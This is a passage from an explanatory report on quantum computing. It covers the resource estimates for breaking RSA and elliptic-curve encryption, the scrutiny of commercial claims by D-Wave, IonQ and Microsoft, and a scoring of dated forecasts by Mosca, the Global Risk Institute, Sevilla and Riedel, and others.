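Cain and colleagues argue that experimenters have already demonstrated most of the parts they need. One group has run fault-tolerant operations on up to 500 atoms, another has trapped 6,100 atoms (without computing on them), and others have replaced lost atoms while a machine was running. Cain and colleagues think these techniques are compatible, but their design needs somewhat better performance than existing machines offer. The 11,961-atom version needs an error rate of 0.07 percent for a 90 percent chance of breaking an elliptic-curve key, and a cycle of one millisecond, where recent experiments took several. Thompson's objection is therefore only partly right about the qubits themselves. The larger untested assumption is that all these parts will work together in one machine twenty times the size of any that has computed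 fault-tolerantly.

### Has it factored 21 yet?

Skeptics often propose a simpler test. They note that experimenters factored 15 in 2001 and ask when a quantum computer will factor 21. *Extrapolating quantum factoring* (Cook, 2025) calculates that if 21 followed 15 by about a decade, the record would grow by half a bit every ten years, and quantum computers would reach RSA keys in 20,000 years.

Gidney (2025), in *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?*, doesn't count the experiments that claim to have factored 21, because their designers took shortcuts that amount to knowing the factors. He shows that an honest attempt is over a hundred times harder than factoring 15. Shor's algorithm multiplies a running total by a series of numbers, each the square of the one before (keeping only the remainder). Starting from 2, the multipliers for 15 are

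$$2,\ 4,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1$$

and those for 21 are

$$2,\ 4,\ 16,\ 4,\ 16,\ 4,\ 16,\ 4,\ 16,\ 4.$$

Multiplying by 1 takes no gates, and the first multiplication takes almost none because the total starts at 1. That leaves one other multiplication for 15 and nine for 21. The one for 15 is also unusually easy. It multiplies by 4, and because 15 is one less than a power of 2, this only rotates the bits, which takes two conditional swaps. For 21, the best circuit Gidney knows takes 41 Toffoli gates per multiplication. In all, factoring 15 takes 21 two-qubit gates, compared with 2,405 for factoring 21.

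If one gate in 1,000 fails, the program that factors 15 runs without error 98 percent of the time, and the program that factors 21 does so about 9 percent of the time. Gate error rates fell from around 10 percent in 1996 to 0.1 percent, but this roughly hundredfold improvement has hardly affected the factoring record.

Small problems also have the opposite defect, because they are easy to solve by luck. In April 2026 the QDay Prize competition awarded one bitcoin for breaking a 15-bit elliptic-curve key on a quantum computer. Gidney (2026), in *The predictable failure of the QDay Prize*, reports that a programmer replaced the quantum computer's output with random numbers and got indistinguishable results. The circuit was correct, but the machine was too noisy to contribute anything. An ordinary computer checks each candidate answer, and with so few possibilities, random guesses soon include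 the right one. The organizers accepted the criticism.

Once error correction works, the record could move very quickly. *Quantum Error Correction goes FOOM* (Gidney, 2025) illustrates this with the repetition code. An ordinary bit stored in this code had a half-life of about 100 microseconds in 2014, 3 milliseconds in 2021, 300 milliseconds in 2023 and 2 hours in 2024. In Gidney's model, the lifetime grows exponentially with the number of qubits, which itself grows exponentially with time, so a long lull is followed by a jump. Real progress is less smooth. The last jump came largely from solving the particle-strike problem, and the next unknown source of errors could cause another lull.

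There may also be little time between the first impressive result and one that threatens encryption. By Gidney's figures, breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key takes about twice as many logical qubits and six times as many gates as breaking a 1,024-bit key. Pappalardo and colleagues propose solving a 512-bit discrete logarithm as an intermediate milestone, but that already needs 6,700 cat qubits, more than a quarter of the number needed for RSA-2048. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson compares demanding that quantum computers factor 35 first to asking the Manhattan Project in 1943 for a small nuclear explosion. He says it is better to ask about gate error rates and the overhead of error correction. Gidney would watch whether error-correcting codes keep getting more reliable as they grow, and whether machines that use atoms as qubits can keep replacing the atoms they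 lose.

### A published number and a secret circuit

In December 2025 Aaronson warned that people who estimate the resources needed to break real encryption would at some point stop publishing, and that "for all we know, that point may have been passed already." His example was from March 1940, when the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. They sent the result through military channels, although Frisch had published openly on fission only a year earlier.

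Google partly stopped three months later. Babbush and colleagues published their gate and qubit counts but withheld the circuit, offering instead a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing why. A public program derives about 9,000 test cases from the secret circuit, so Google could not simply pick convenient ones. The program then runs the circuit on those cases and checks its answers and its size. Google released a certificate that the program had run and the circuit had passed.

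The certificate covers only the most resource-intensive subroutine, which adds two points on the elliptic curve. The resources needed for the full algorithm can be derived from those of this subroutine by standard methods, but readers have to take the estimate of half a million physical qubits on trust. A bug undermined an earlier version of the proof, according to the paper's acknowledgments.

Cryptographers mostly disliked the comparison with 1940. Nadia Heninger told Aaronson that her field had debated the question for decades and favored publishing after a waiting period, often 90 days. Aaronson largely came around to this view. He also doubted that Google's secrecy would last, since other groups now know that a smaller circuit exists. The Caltech team briefed US officials and then published. IonQ, which builds trapped-ion machines, has advertised a complete blueprint for breaking a 256-bit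 curve with 20,000 qubits in under 26 days.

The comparison is also inexact, because Frisch and Peierls kept their estimate secret, while Google published its estimate and withheld the method. Google reasoned that people who overestimate the resources an attack needs will put off replacing their encryption. The estimate is more useful than the method to someone who only wants to know how large the machine must be.

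When the method is secret, forecasters still can't judge how much further the estimate might fall. A reader asked Aaronson whether Google's hidden circuit left room for large improvements. He could answer only in general terms, saying that some improvement was almost certain and that at most a factor of about 100 remained, because the machine needs enough qubits to write down the key. Even that limit deserves caution, because the 2024 arithmetic broke a similar one that most experts had believed in.

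If the numbers also disappear, silence becomes hard to interpret. The leading estimate for RSA-2048 on a flat grid stayed at 20 million qubits from 2019 to 2025, and outsiders could reasonably infer that nobody had found anything much better. A similar gap after 2026 might mean that progress had stopped or that it had gone secret, so the last public figure would be only an upper limit. (Forecasters who track how much computing power an AI system needs for a given ability have the same difficulty when companies keep their methods to themselves.)

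In December 2026, the US and British governments confirmed a discovery affecting cryptography but gave no numbers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report a joint statement by US agencies that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that a day later the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

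## Commercial hype and its corrections

Companies were selling quantum computers more than a decade before anyone showed that a larger error-correcting code could have a lower error rate than a smaller one. Outside researchers checked many of the sales claims and usually found much less than the companies had advertised. But people on both sides of the feasibility dispute drew conclusions that neither these corrections nor the continued funding could support.

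### D-Wave's shrinking claim

In February 2007 about 300 people gathered in a Silicon Valley museum to watch a computer in Vancouver solve a Sudoku. D-Wave, the Canadian company that built the 16-qubit machine, Orion, called it the world's first commercially viable quantum computer. Physics World's *Quantum computing – a commercial reality?* (2007) reported that, by D-Wave's own account, Orion took about 100 times as long as the best classical program on one of the company's PCs.

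D-Wave's executives acknowledged more uncertainty than the headlines conveyed. In The Register's *D-Wave qubits in the era of Quantum Computing* (2007), co-founder Geordie Rose said that noise might make the design "dead-end after 16 qubits". Chief executive Herb Martin admitted some uncertainty about whether the machine was performing quantum computations, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Scientists Dubious of Quantum Computing Claims* (2007). He also called a general-purpose quantum computer "a waste of time".

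D-Wave's machines are annealers. Each qubit stands for a variable that can be +1 or −1, and the user sets how strongly each connected pair is pushed toward equal or opposite values. The machine starts with every qubit in superposition and gradually turns these couplings on, so that the qubits ideally settle into the arrangement that best satisfies them. Physicists call this kind of problem a spin glass, and many scheduling and routing problems can be put in the same form. Simulated annealing, a classical method, searches for the same arrangement by flipping variables at random while lowering a simulated temperature.

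By 2013 the claims had grown. In his slides, Troyer (2013) quoted a news report's claim that the design might solve some science and business problems "millions of times faster". That May, Catherine McGeoch and Cong Wang reported a speedup of 3,600 times. They had compared the annealer, which doesn't guarantee the best answer, only with exact solvers, which do. Aaronson recalls in *Insert D-Wave Post Here* that the speedup disappeared once the classical computer could also use methods without that guarantee.

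Rønnow, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Defining and detecting quantum speedup*, ran a fairer test on a 503-qubit D-Wave Two. They gave it random spin glasses and counted how many runs it needed to find the best answer at least once with 99 percent probability. If one run succeeds with probability $s$, that number is

$$R = \frac{\log(1-0.99)}{\log(1-s)},$$

which is 44 runs for $s = 0.1$. They then divided the classical time by the quantum time and watched how the ratio changed as the problems grew.

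The paper describes two ways this ratio can mislead. The D-Wave Two couldn't run for less than 20 microseconds, which was longer than its problems needed. It wasted the most time on the smallest problems, so it could seem to gain on the classical computer as problems got larger. It also used one qubit per variable, and the qubits all worked at once. A classical chip with one small processor per variable would get the same benefit without quantum effects, so the team divided the ratio by the number of variables.

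After this adjustment, the annealer did worse relative to simulated annealing as the problems grew. On individual problems it was sometimes up to 10 times faster, but in many cases it was at least 100 times slower. The Register (2014) reported that D-Wave disputed the study. Matthias Troyer, who led the work, said in Scientific American's *Quantum Computer Fails Speed Test* that the device might still have a speedup that these tests had not found. *Probing for quantum speedup in spin glass problems with planted solutions* (Hen, Job and colleagues, 2015) looked for a speedup on problems of adjustable difficulty. It found none on the hardest problems, but couldn't rule one out on some easier ones.

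In January 2017 D-Wave claimed a 2,500-fold speedup, this time against strong classical competitors. Aaronson thought the skeptics now had to respond, and they did within about six weeks. Salvatore Mandrà, Helmut Katzgraber and Creighton Thomas noticed that the chosen problems could be restated as matching, a pairing problem that an algorithm from the 1960s solves quickly. Katzgraber told Aaronson that slightly different problems might produce a speedup that survived. He expected any such speedup to come from D-Wave having built expensive hardware for one kind of problem.

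D-Wave's next major claim was about physics instead of optimization. In *Computational supremacy in quantum simulation*, King, Nocera and colleagues (2024) used the annealer to simulate magnetic materials passing quickly through a phase transition. This problem suits the machine much better than optimization does, since the machine's qubits follow the same equations as the model. Physicists at the Flatiron Institute partly overturned this claim. D-Wave (2026) replied in May that its result "stands", and its defenders pointed to one arrangement the Flatiron method couldn't handle, the biclique, in which every qubit in one half of the machine connects to every qubit in the other.

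That defense lasted less than a month. *Truncated Wigner dynamics of biclique quantum spin glasses* (Sels, 2026) reproduced the biclique's overall statistics with a nearly classical approximation that needs little enough computation to handle tens of thousands of qubits. In September, *Numerical simulation of D-Wave's quantum advantage experiment with time-dependent variational Monte Carlo* (Wiersema, 2026) roughly matched the annealer's accuracy on most of the cases that have a reliable answer to compare against. Wiersema, who co-authored D-Wave's original paper, used a method that still performs poorly on larger examples of one three-dimensional lattice. Part of the claim therefore survives, though it is far from the business problems of 2013. D-Wave now also offers general-purpose machines of the type its chief executive dismissed in 2007.

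### Optimization, finance and machine learning

Other companies promised that future general-purpose quantum computers would bring large gains on ordinary commercial problems. Many of these promises rely on Grover's algorithm, which finds an item among $N$ possibilities in about $\sqrt{N}$ steps. A search that takes a classical computer a trillion steps would take a quantum computer about a million.

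Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, calculated what such a speedup would be worth. They imagined a quantum computer with 10,000 logical qubits, each gate taking 10 microseconds, and compared it with a single classical chip of the size of an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. Suppose the quantum computer has to evaluate some function $X$ times and the classical chip $X^2$ times. If one evaluation takes $t_q$ on the quantum computer and $t_c$ on the chip, the quantum computer is faster only when

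$$X\,t_q < X^2\,t_c, \quad\text{that is,}\quad X > \frac{t_q}{t_c}.$$

A chip designed for the task could do 550 trillion simple multiplications a second, about 50 billion times as many as the quantum computer's 10,500. Even if each evaluation were a single multiplication, the quantum computer would need about two months to catch up. If each evaluation took 1,000 multiplications, catching up would take about 160 years.

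With a larger speedup, where the classical chip needs $X^4$ evaluations instead of $X^2$, the quantum computer can perform up to 2.8 million multiplications per evaluation and still beat the chip within two weeks. Hoefler and colleagues conclude that quantum computers are promising for simulating chemistry and materials and for breaking codes. They rule out current quantum algorithms for weather forecasting, much of machine learning, and speeding up the random simulations that banks use to price risk. In 2026, Rigetti's chief executive was still naming weather and finance as uses.

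Large data sets are another obstacle. The hypothetical quantum computer reads a billion bits a second, a ten-thousandth of the classical chip's rate, so loading a terabyte would take over two hours instead of less than a second. This delay removes the quantum advantage from many machine-learning proposals, however fast the computation runs after loading.

The paper is persuasive because it makes generous assumptions about the quantum computer, and because all three authors had worked at Microsoft, which was trying to build one. It does not rule out better algorithms, but theory limits where they might be found. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, reports a November proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The proof shows that a quantum computer can read exponentially less of its input than a classical one only if the problem has special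 structure.

Some quantum machine-learning algorithms had seemed to offer exponential speedups, the best known being one for recommending products to customers. Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash found it in 2016. Its running time grew only as a power of the logarithm of the number of customers and products, and all classical methods known at the time were exponentially slower. Two years later Ewin Tang, an 18-year-old student of Aaronson's at the University of Texas, found a classical algorithm that eliminated this exponential advantage while trying to prove that no such algorithm existed.

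The quantum algorithm relied on data already stored in a way that made it easy to load into a quantum state. Tang saw that the same storage lets a classical computer quickly pick entries at random, with larger entries more likely to be picked. Because customers' tastes follow a fairly small number of patterns, a modest sample of this kind is enough to make good recommendations. Tang's first version was too slow to be practical, but it reduced the quantum advantage from exponential to polynomial. She and others then "dequantized" several related algorithms in the same way.

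*The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) uses recommendation systems to discuss whether a quantum advantage is predictable, meaning that good evidence for it exists before anyone builds the machine. Shor's algorithm has much stronger evidence of this kind, because people have searched for a fast classical factoring method for decades without finding one. Nobody had searched nearly as hard for a classical rival to the quantum recommendation algorithm.

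### Microsoft's Majorana qubits

Microsoft pursued a qubit meant to need much less error correction. In theory, a pair of states called Majorana zero modes can form at opposite ends of a superconducting wire and store information jointly, so noise at only one end could neither reveal nor change it.

In 2018 a Microsoft-backed team in Delft reported in *Nature* that the conductance of such a wire leveled off at exactly the value theory predicted. The physicists Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik asked for the underlying data and found that the paper had left out measurements that didn't fit. The team retracted the paper in 2021. A panel of outside experts found no evidence of deliberate deception and thought the researchers had been carried away by excitement.

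In February 2025 Microsoft announced Majorana 1, a chip with eight topological qubits, and said that useful machines were "years, not decades" away. The accompanying *Nature* paper showed only a way to measure whether a wire held an even or odd number of electrons. The journal's editors said in the published review file that the results were not evidence of Majorana modes, because more ordinary states can produce similar readings. Henry Legg, a physicist at St Andrews, also argued that Microsoft's test for suitable wires could pass or fail the same device depending on the range of data included. Microsoft stood by the test.

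In March 2026 Kalai wrote that it was still an open question whether anyone had demonstrated Majorana modes. Aaronson had argued that a dozen experiments by different companies all contradicted Kalai, who replied that many experiments had claimed to see Majorana modes too. This is a reasonable warning about counting papers, but it is weaker against the error-correction results. A Majorana claim depends on ruling out other explanations for an electrical signal, while an error-correction claim can be checked by measuring whether a larger code makes fewer errors.

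### Fifteen to thirty years

On January 7, 2025, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told financial analysts that 15 years would be early for "very useful quantum computers", that 30 would be late, and that many people would believe 20. The next day Rigetti's shares fell by about 45 percent, IonQ's by 39 percent and D-Wave's by 36 percent. No experiment had failed. William Oliver, who has a quantum computing company himself, gave *Scientific American* the same 20-year figure in 2026.

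At an Nvidia event in March, Huang said he had been surprised to learn that quantum computing companies were publicly traded. By the autumn all three companies' shares were well above their price before his remark. The financial site Boardroom Alpha valued D-Wave at $10.8 billion in a summary accompanying the company's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). In January 2026 Honeywell announced plans for a public offering of Quantinuum, which it controlled.

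### Is there a hype cycle?

People often explain such swings with the "hype cycle", a curve that Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the consulting firm Gartner, introduced in 1995. Its vertical axis, which has no units, shows expectations for a new technology. These rise to a peak, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climb slowly to a plateau as people learn what the technology is good for.

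PostQuantum's *Quantum Contrarianism* suggests that every transformative technology seems to go through a hype cycle, and gives AI, 5G and cryptocurrency as examples. All three survived, so they can't show how often technologies recover from the trough. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's hype cycle charts for 2000 to 2016 and found that only a handful of more than 200 technologies had moved along the curve roughly as drawn. Over 50 appeared for only a single year. The curve describes some successful technologies in hindsight, but the evidence doesn't support it as a general law.

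Quantum computing doesn't fit the hype cycle well. Venture funding fell from about $2.2 billion in 2022 to $1.2 billion in 2023, which looks like the start of a trough, but venture investment was falling in most industries that year. The curve attributes the recovery to practical use, but funding rose to a record in 2025, before the machines had any established commercial use. Press attention has also had several peaks, including D-Wave's demonstration in 2007 and Google's experiment in 2019. A forecaster who noticed one of these peaks could not have used the curve to predict what would come next.

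### "What's wrong with a little bit of hype?"

Yuval Boger put this question to Aaronson in The Quantum Insider's *Podcast with Scott Aaronson, Professor of Computer Science, UT Austin* (2026). He said that building a quantum computer takes a lot of money and that investors need a vision to believe in. Boger is the chief commercial officer of QuEra, so raising money is a practical matter for him.

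Aaronson replied that telling the truth requires more than avoiding false statements. A company can accurately say that its quantum computer recognized handwriting or picked stocks, and leave out that a laptop could have done it just as well. He argued that this does harm because the public eventually stops trusting the whole field, as happened to AI several times, and in the meantime the least responsible companies get the funding.

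The second reason has more support so far. Researchers have corrected D-Wave's claims for over a decade, and investors still value the company in the billions, so any loss of trust has been slow to affect its share price. At the end of 2025 Aaronson said the companies working on the real technical problems were "almost entirely disjoint" from those selling a story to investors and governments. He singled out IonQ for telling governments that quantum computers, unlike AI, won't hallucinate because they are deterministic. In fact, their measurement results are generally random. An IonQ investor responded by promising to post about Aaronson every day until his university fired him.

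This is one expert's impression, and the two groups were already starting to merge. In 2025 IonQ bought Oxford Ionics, whose work Aaronson had called among the year's most impressive in the same post. The money IonQ raised from investors had paid for serious technical work, which is the best argument for Boger's side. But it doesn't show that the exaggeration was necessary, since Quantinuum and Google made more progress with less of it.

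### What false claims and large investments are evidence of

False commercial claims are weak evidence that quantum computers can't work, because companies have reasons to exaggerate whether or not the technology will eventually succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that false claims are made about 80 percent of technologies that will work and 90 percent of those that won't. Someone who starts out 50 percent confident that a technology will work should then drop only to 47 percent after seeing a false claim about it. Between 2013 and 2017, as one claimed D-Wave speedup after another failed to hold up, the failure rate of the best ion gates fell to 0.1 percent. D-Wave's annealers did not use error correction, so their failures were almost no evidence about machines that would.

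A false claim counts against the company that made it and the particular use it advertised. Tang's result is a good reason to doubt an exponential quantum speedup for recommendation systems, but it doesn't cast doubt on Shor's algorithm.

Enthusiasts are mistaken to treat investment as evidence that quantum computers will work. A fund that pays $1 for a stake worth $20 if the technology succeeds, and nothing if it fails, breaks even on average at a 5 percent chance of success. Investors may also hope to sell to someone more optimistic, and governments may pay because they fear a rival will get there first. Investment would be stronger evidence if it came from people who had seen unpublished results and would lose heavily if they were wrong. A share price that falls by 40 percent after a remark by the head of another company mostly reflects opinion.

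## Dated forecasts of quantum computers and how they scored

Few people who argued about quantum computers put a date or a probability on what they expected. Among the forecasts due by December 2026, those from builders and their funders mostly gave dates that were too early, in one case by more than a decade. The best-known pessimist expected failures that didn't happen. Most forecasts of when someone will break RSA-2048 concern dates from 2028 onward, so nobody can score them fully yet.

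### Roadmaps and promises

In 2002 the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), which funded research for US intelligence agencies, asked a panel of experts for a roadmap. The panel's goal for 2007 was to encode one logical qubit in about ten physical ones, correct it repeatedly, and transfer its state to another set of physical qubits. Its goal for 2012 was a system of about 50 physical qubits and several logical qubits that would perform every operation fault tolerance requires and run a small version of a relevant algorithm.

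Mikhail Dyakonov scored the roadmap in its deadline year, in *State of the art and prospects for quantum computing*. He thought a benevolent jury might accept the first two goals for 2007 as partly met, but he called the expectations for 2012 "wildly off the mark". He was right about 2012, since researchers first applied hundreds of gates to logical qubits in late 2023. Aaronson (2023), in *Staggering toward quantum fault-tolerance*, considered that experiment plausibly the field's top experimental advance of the year. Perlin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Execution of Error-Corrected Quantum Algorithms*, came closer to the roadmap's goal by running two small algorithms on Quantinuum's ion traps with only fault-tolerant components. Their largest run used 12 logical qubits, 97 physical qubits and 2,132 two-qubit gates. According to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November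 2026* (2026), they did not establish fault tolerance for the computation as a whole. Researchers therefore met the 2012 goal 11 to 14 years late, depending on how strictly one reads it.

The panel's dates were partly targets. In a call for proposals, ARO and ARDA, which jointly ran the government's quantum computing program, told applicants to link their milestones clearly to the roadmap. An ambitious date can be useful to a funder even if few people believe it, which is a good reason not to treat it as a forecast.

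Dyakonov (2019) drew a much stronger conclusion from the delay, answering the title question of *When will we have a quantum computer?* with "never!" He also thought Google was exaggerating when it said that its 72-qubit chip would demonstrate quantum supremacy. Google announced that it had achieved supremacy later that year with only 53 qubits, though classical computers eventually matched the result. Scott Aaronson had made a better forecast in July 2017, when he told Airhart (2017), in *When Will We Have Quantum Computers?*, that someone might achieve quantum supremacy in the next few years.

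Google's own forecasts about usefulness were less accurate. *Commercialize Quantum Technologies in Five Years*, a 2017 *Nature* comment by Mohseni, Read and colleagues, gave a deadline of 2022, which passed without any established commercial advantage. In February 2025, Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum work and co-wrote the comment, again predicted commercial applications within five years (The Quantum Insider, *Google Quantum AI Head Sees Commercial Quantum Within Five Years*, 2025), which moved the expected date to 2030.

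In November 2025, IBM said it expected the wider research community to confirm the first cases of quantum advantage by the end of 2026. IBM announced its own case in July, but classical computers soon reproduced the results of the first version, and outside researchers have had little time to challenge the revised version.

Most of the companies' roadmaps set 2028 or 2029 as the target for fault-tolerant machines, so they can't be scored yet. One of the boldest is from QuEra, which promises thousands of logical qubits by then, each built from 20 physical qubits, according to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026). Academic computer scientists were more cautious. In January, Wu and Yuen (2026) described large, fully fault-tolerant machines as "a long-term objective" and expected small numbers of logical qubits in the near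 and medium term.

### Mosca's one in seven

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, was one of the first to give probabilities. In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015), he estimated a one-in-seven chance that someone would break RSA-2048 by 2026 and a one-half chance by 2031. As of December 2026, nobody is known to have done it.

This miss says very little about Mosca as a forecaster. If one in seven was exactly right, nothing would happen six times out of seven. Compare him with an imaginary rival who gave the event a 1 percent chance. The rival gave a probability of 0.99 to what actually happened, and Mosca gave it about 0.86, so the evidence favors the rival by a factor of

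$$\frac{0.99}{6/7} \approx 1.16.$$

Someone who had trusted the two equally should now favor the rival by only 54 percent to 46. If Mosca had made 20 such forecasts about unrelated events and none had happened, that would be substantial evidence against him, because the chance of 20 misses if his odds were right is $(6/7)^{20}$, or less than 5 percent. But forecasts about quantum computers are related. If hardware is late, every forecast that relied on it fails, so a long list of misses may amount to one or two independent tests.

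The size of the miss is more informative. Machines with suitable error rates have hundreds of physical qubits, while the most careful design for breaking RSA-2048 on a flat grid needs about 900,000. The second half of Mosca's forecast also looks early. Given that RSA-2048 survived 2026, his two numbers imply a probability of

$$\frac{1/2 - 1/7}{1 - 1/7} = \frac{5}{12},$$

or about 42 percent, that it falls in the five years after that. Experts now give roughly that probability for a ten-year period, in a survey that Mosca himself runs.

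### The experts' rising numbers

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body for the financial industry, has published its expert survey every year since 2019. For the latest edition, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani asked 26 experts when a quantum computer would be able to break widely used encryption. On average, the experts put the probability at 28 to 49 percent within 10 years and 51 to 70 percent within 15. Each figure is a range because the experts' answers can be read pessimistically or optimistically.

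Mosca and Piani conclude that the timeline has accelerated. But part of the increase in the probability for "the next ten years" would have happened even if nobody had changed their mind about the expected date, because the ten-year window ends a year later each time the question is asked a year later.

The earlier surveys show how large this effect is. Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023 Executive Summary* (2023) gives averages of 6 percent within 5 years and 27 percent within 10 for the 2022 survey. That is an increase of about 4 percentage points for each extra year, so experts who learned nothing new should have said about 31 percent for the next ten years in 2023, and the actual average was 31 percent. By the same reasoning, the average should have been about 39 percent in 2025, but the comparable (optimistic) figure was 49 percent. So about 8 points of the increase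 since 2023 came from the passage of time and about 10 from a change of opinion or a change in who answered. With 26 respondents, a few people can move the average by several points.

Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses that Mosca and Marco Piani work for evolutionQ, which sells products to protect against quantum attacks. The probabilities come from the experts, not the company, but many of those experts also build quantum computers for a living.

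A more cautious forecast came at the end of 2018, when a panel of the US National Academies wrote that it was "highly unexpected" that anyone would build a machine able to break RSA-2048 within the next decade (quoted in Sevilla and Riedel, *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, 2020). That forecast has held for eight of its ten years. Dyakonov's 2019 paper turned it into a flat statement that no quantum computer would break RSA-2048 in that time, which the panel had been careful not to write.

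### An extrapolation from 39 papers

Jaime Sevilla and Jess Riedel thought that nearly all existing forecasts came from expert opinion, and they tried to extrapolate from data instead. They needed one number that captured both the size of a machine and the quality of its gates. They called it the generalized logical qubit. For a machine with $N$ physical qubits and a two-qubit error rate of $p$, it is

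$$N\left[\frac{4\log\left(\sqrt{10}\,p/p_L\right)}{\log\left(p_{th}/p\right)}+1\right]^{-2},$$

where $p_{th}$ is the surface code's threshold of about 1 percent and $p_L = 10^{-18}$ is the logical error rate they wanted. The expression in brackets, squared, is the number of physical qubits per logical qubit. For an error rate of 0.1 percent it is $63^2$, or 3,969, so a 100-qubit machine of that quality has a score of 0.025. They took a score of 1 as proof of concept for fault tolerance and a score of 4,100 as enough to break RSA-2048.

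The score is undefined for machines above the threshold, which in 2020 included most of them, so Sevilla and Riedel extrapolated the number of qubits and the error rate separately. From 39 papers on superconducting machines between 2007 and 2020, they kept only those that set a new record for either measure. They fitted an exponential trend to each set of records and combined the two trends. To measure the uncertainty, they repeated this on a thousand random resamplings of the papers. A typical resampling had just 11 records for qubits and 6 for error rates.

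| Milestone | 5% chance by | 50% chance by | 95% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept (score of 1) | Early 2026 | Early 2030 | Early 2033 |
| Breaking RSA-2048 (score of 4,100) | Mid 2039 | Early 2050 | Mid 2058 |

Sevilla and Riedel considered these dates optimistic because the model uses only the best results, ignores the trade-off between having many qubits and having good ones, and assumes that exponential progress never slows. They wanted anyone predicting an earlier date to admit to assuming faster progress than the trend, and did not present the percentages as their own beliefs. When they tested the method by predicting recent years from earlier data, nine of ten actual values fell within the 90 percent range. However, fitting only the data from 2014 onward moved the early end of the forecast range much earlier, so the result depended heavily on which years they included.

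The proof-of-concept forecast has held by the model's own measure. Even a 1,000-qubit superconducting machine with 0.1 percent errors would have a score of only 0.25. But the score completely misses what happened in the meantime. It requires the first logical qubit to fail once in $10^{18}$ operations, while Google's 2024 memory showed that error correction works with a qubit that failed about once in 700 cycles. Someone who took "proof of concept" in its ordinary sense could say that it arrived early, or object that Google stored a qubit and did not compute with it. (The paper's conclusion also gives 2024 instead of 2026 for this milestone, which doesn't match its own results.)

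The RSA forecast has a more serious problem, because breaking RSA is now thought to require a much smaller machine. A score of 4,100 corresponds to about 16 million physical qubits with 0.1 percent errors, close to the 20 million that Gidney and Ekerå estimated in 2019. The estimate has since fallen to about 900,000 qubits, which corresponds to a score of only 226. Assuming steady growth between the model's two milestones, the date by which there is a 5 percent chance moves from 2039 to about 2034, and the median moves from 2050 to about 2043. With the 100,000 qubits of the less proven Pinnacle design, the dates would be about 2031 and 2038.

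Sevilla and Riedel allowed for surprises in the hardware, citing a study in which about a third of 37 technology trends had a sharp break at some point. But they treated the size of the machine needed as a constant, and it fell sharply without any break in the hardware trend. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein reports that in a 2023 talk he called it a common mistake to ignore advances in algorithms (Bernstein 2026). He gave a 50 percent chance that someone would secretly break RSA-2048 by 2029, which may never be possible to check, and the same chance that a public machine would break it by 2032.

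### "A decade ago you said you were 35"

In November 2025 Aaronson wrote that it was now "a live possibility" that a fault-tolerant quantum computer would run Shor's algorithm before the next US presidential election, in November 2028. When a reader asked whether he meant that it would break encryption, he replied that a fully fault-tolerant run that merely factored 15 would count, because he found it hard to see what could stop progress after that. Another reader asked how large a number he expected it to factor, and he committed only to 15.

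Cryptocurrency news sites quoted the sentence as a warning about Bitcoin, even though factoring 15 takes a few dozen gates and breaking Bitcoin's encryption takes tens of millions.

The small version could well happen in time, given what Perlin and colleagues have already run, though people may argue about whether a particular demonstration was "fully" fault-tolerant. But Aaronson called it "a live possibility" without giving a probability, so it can't count against him if 2028 passes without one. Craig Gidney took a much bigger risk by giving a probability above 90 percent for very reliable logical gates before 2030.

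One commenter accused Aaronson of saying just a year earlier that such machines were decades away. Aaronson asked to see the quote. A month later, he said people often asked why he had reversed himself, which a friend likened to asking why someone who said he was 35 a decade ago now says he is 45.

The joke answers part of the charge well. Someone who had always expected quantum computers around 2030 would have called them distant in 2015 and close in 2025 without changing their mind. The same effect raises the experts' ten-year numbers, whereas Google's forecast stayed at five years even as time passed. Aaronson's earlier posts also don't support the commenter. *And yet quantum computing continues to progress* already said it would be a surprise if hundreds of fault-tolerant qubits were not possible within a decade.

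But Aaronson said his own views had shifted too. The 2023 experiment with logical qubits moved his timelines forward, and the gate error rates of 2025 made him take the companies' roadmaps more seriously. In April 2026, Aaronson (2026) reported that hardware experts whose judgment he trusted more than his own expected code-breaking machines to be possible by around 2029, but he added, "I'm not a timing guy." The same month, in a comment under *Before we start on quantum*, he wrote that neither he nor anyone else knew whether it would happen by 2030.

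### Who erred, and in which direction

| Who | When | Claim | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARDA panel | 2002 | Small algorithm on several logical qubits by 2012 | 11 to 14 years late |
| Dyakonov | 2012 | The field will soon collapse | Wrong |
| Mosca | 2015 | RSA-2048 broken: 1 in 7 by 2026, 1 in 2 by 2031 | Not broken; second date open |
| Mohseni and colleagues | 2017 | Commercial use in five years | Missed |
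| Aaronson, in Airhart | 2017 | Quantum supremacy possible in the next few years | Claimed in 2019 |
| National Academies | 2018 | Breaking RSA-2048 within a decade "highly unexpected" | Holding, two years left |
| Sevilla and Riedel | 2020 | Under 5% for proof of concept before 2026 | Held by their measure |
| Sevilla and Riedel | 2020 | Under 5% for RSA-2048 before 2039 | Open; target out of date |
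| Global Risk Institute | 2022 | 6% for RSA-2048 within 5 years, 27% within 10 | Open |
| Bernstein | 2023 | 50% for RSA-2048 by 2029 in secret, by 2032 in public | Open |
| Jensen Huang | 2025 | "Very useful" machines in 15 to 30 years | Open |
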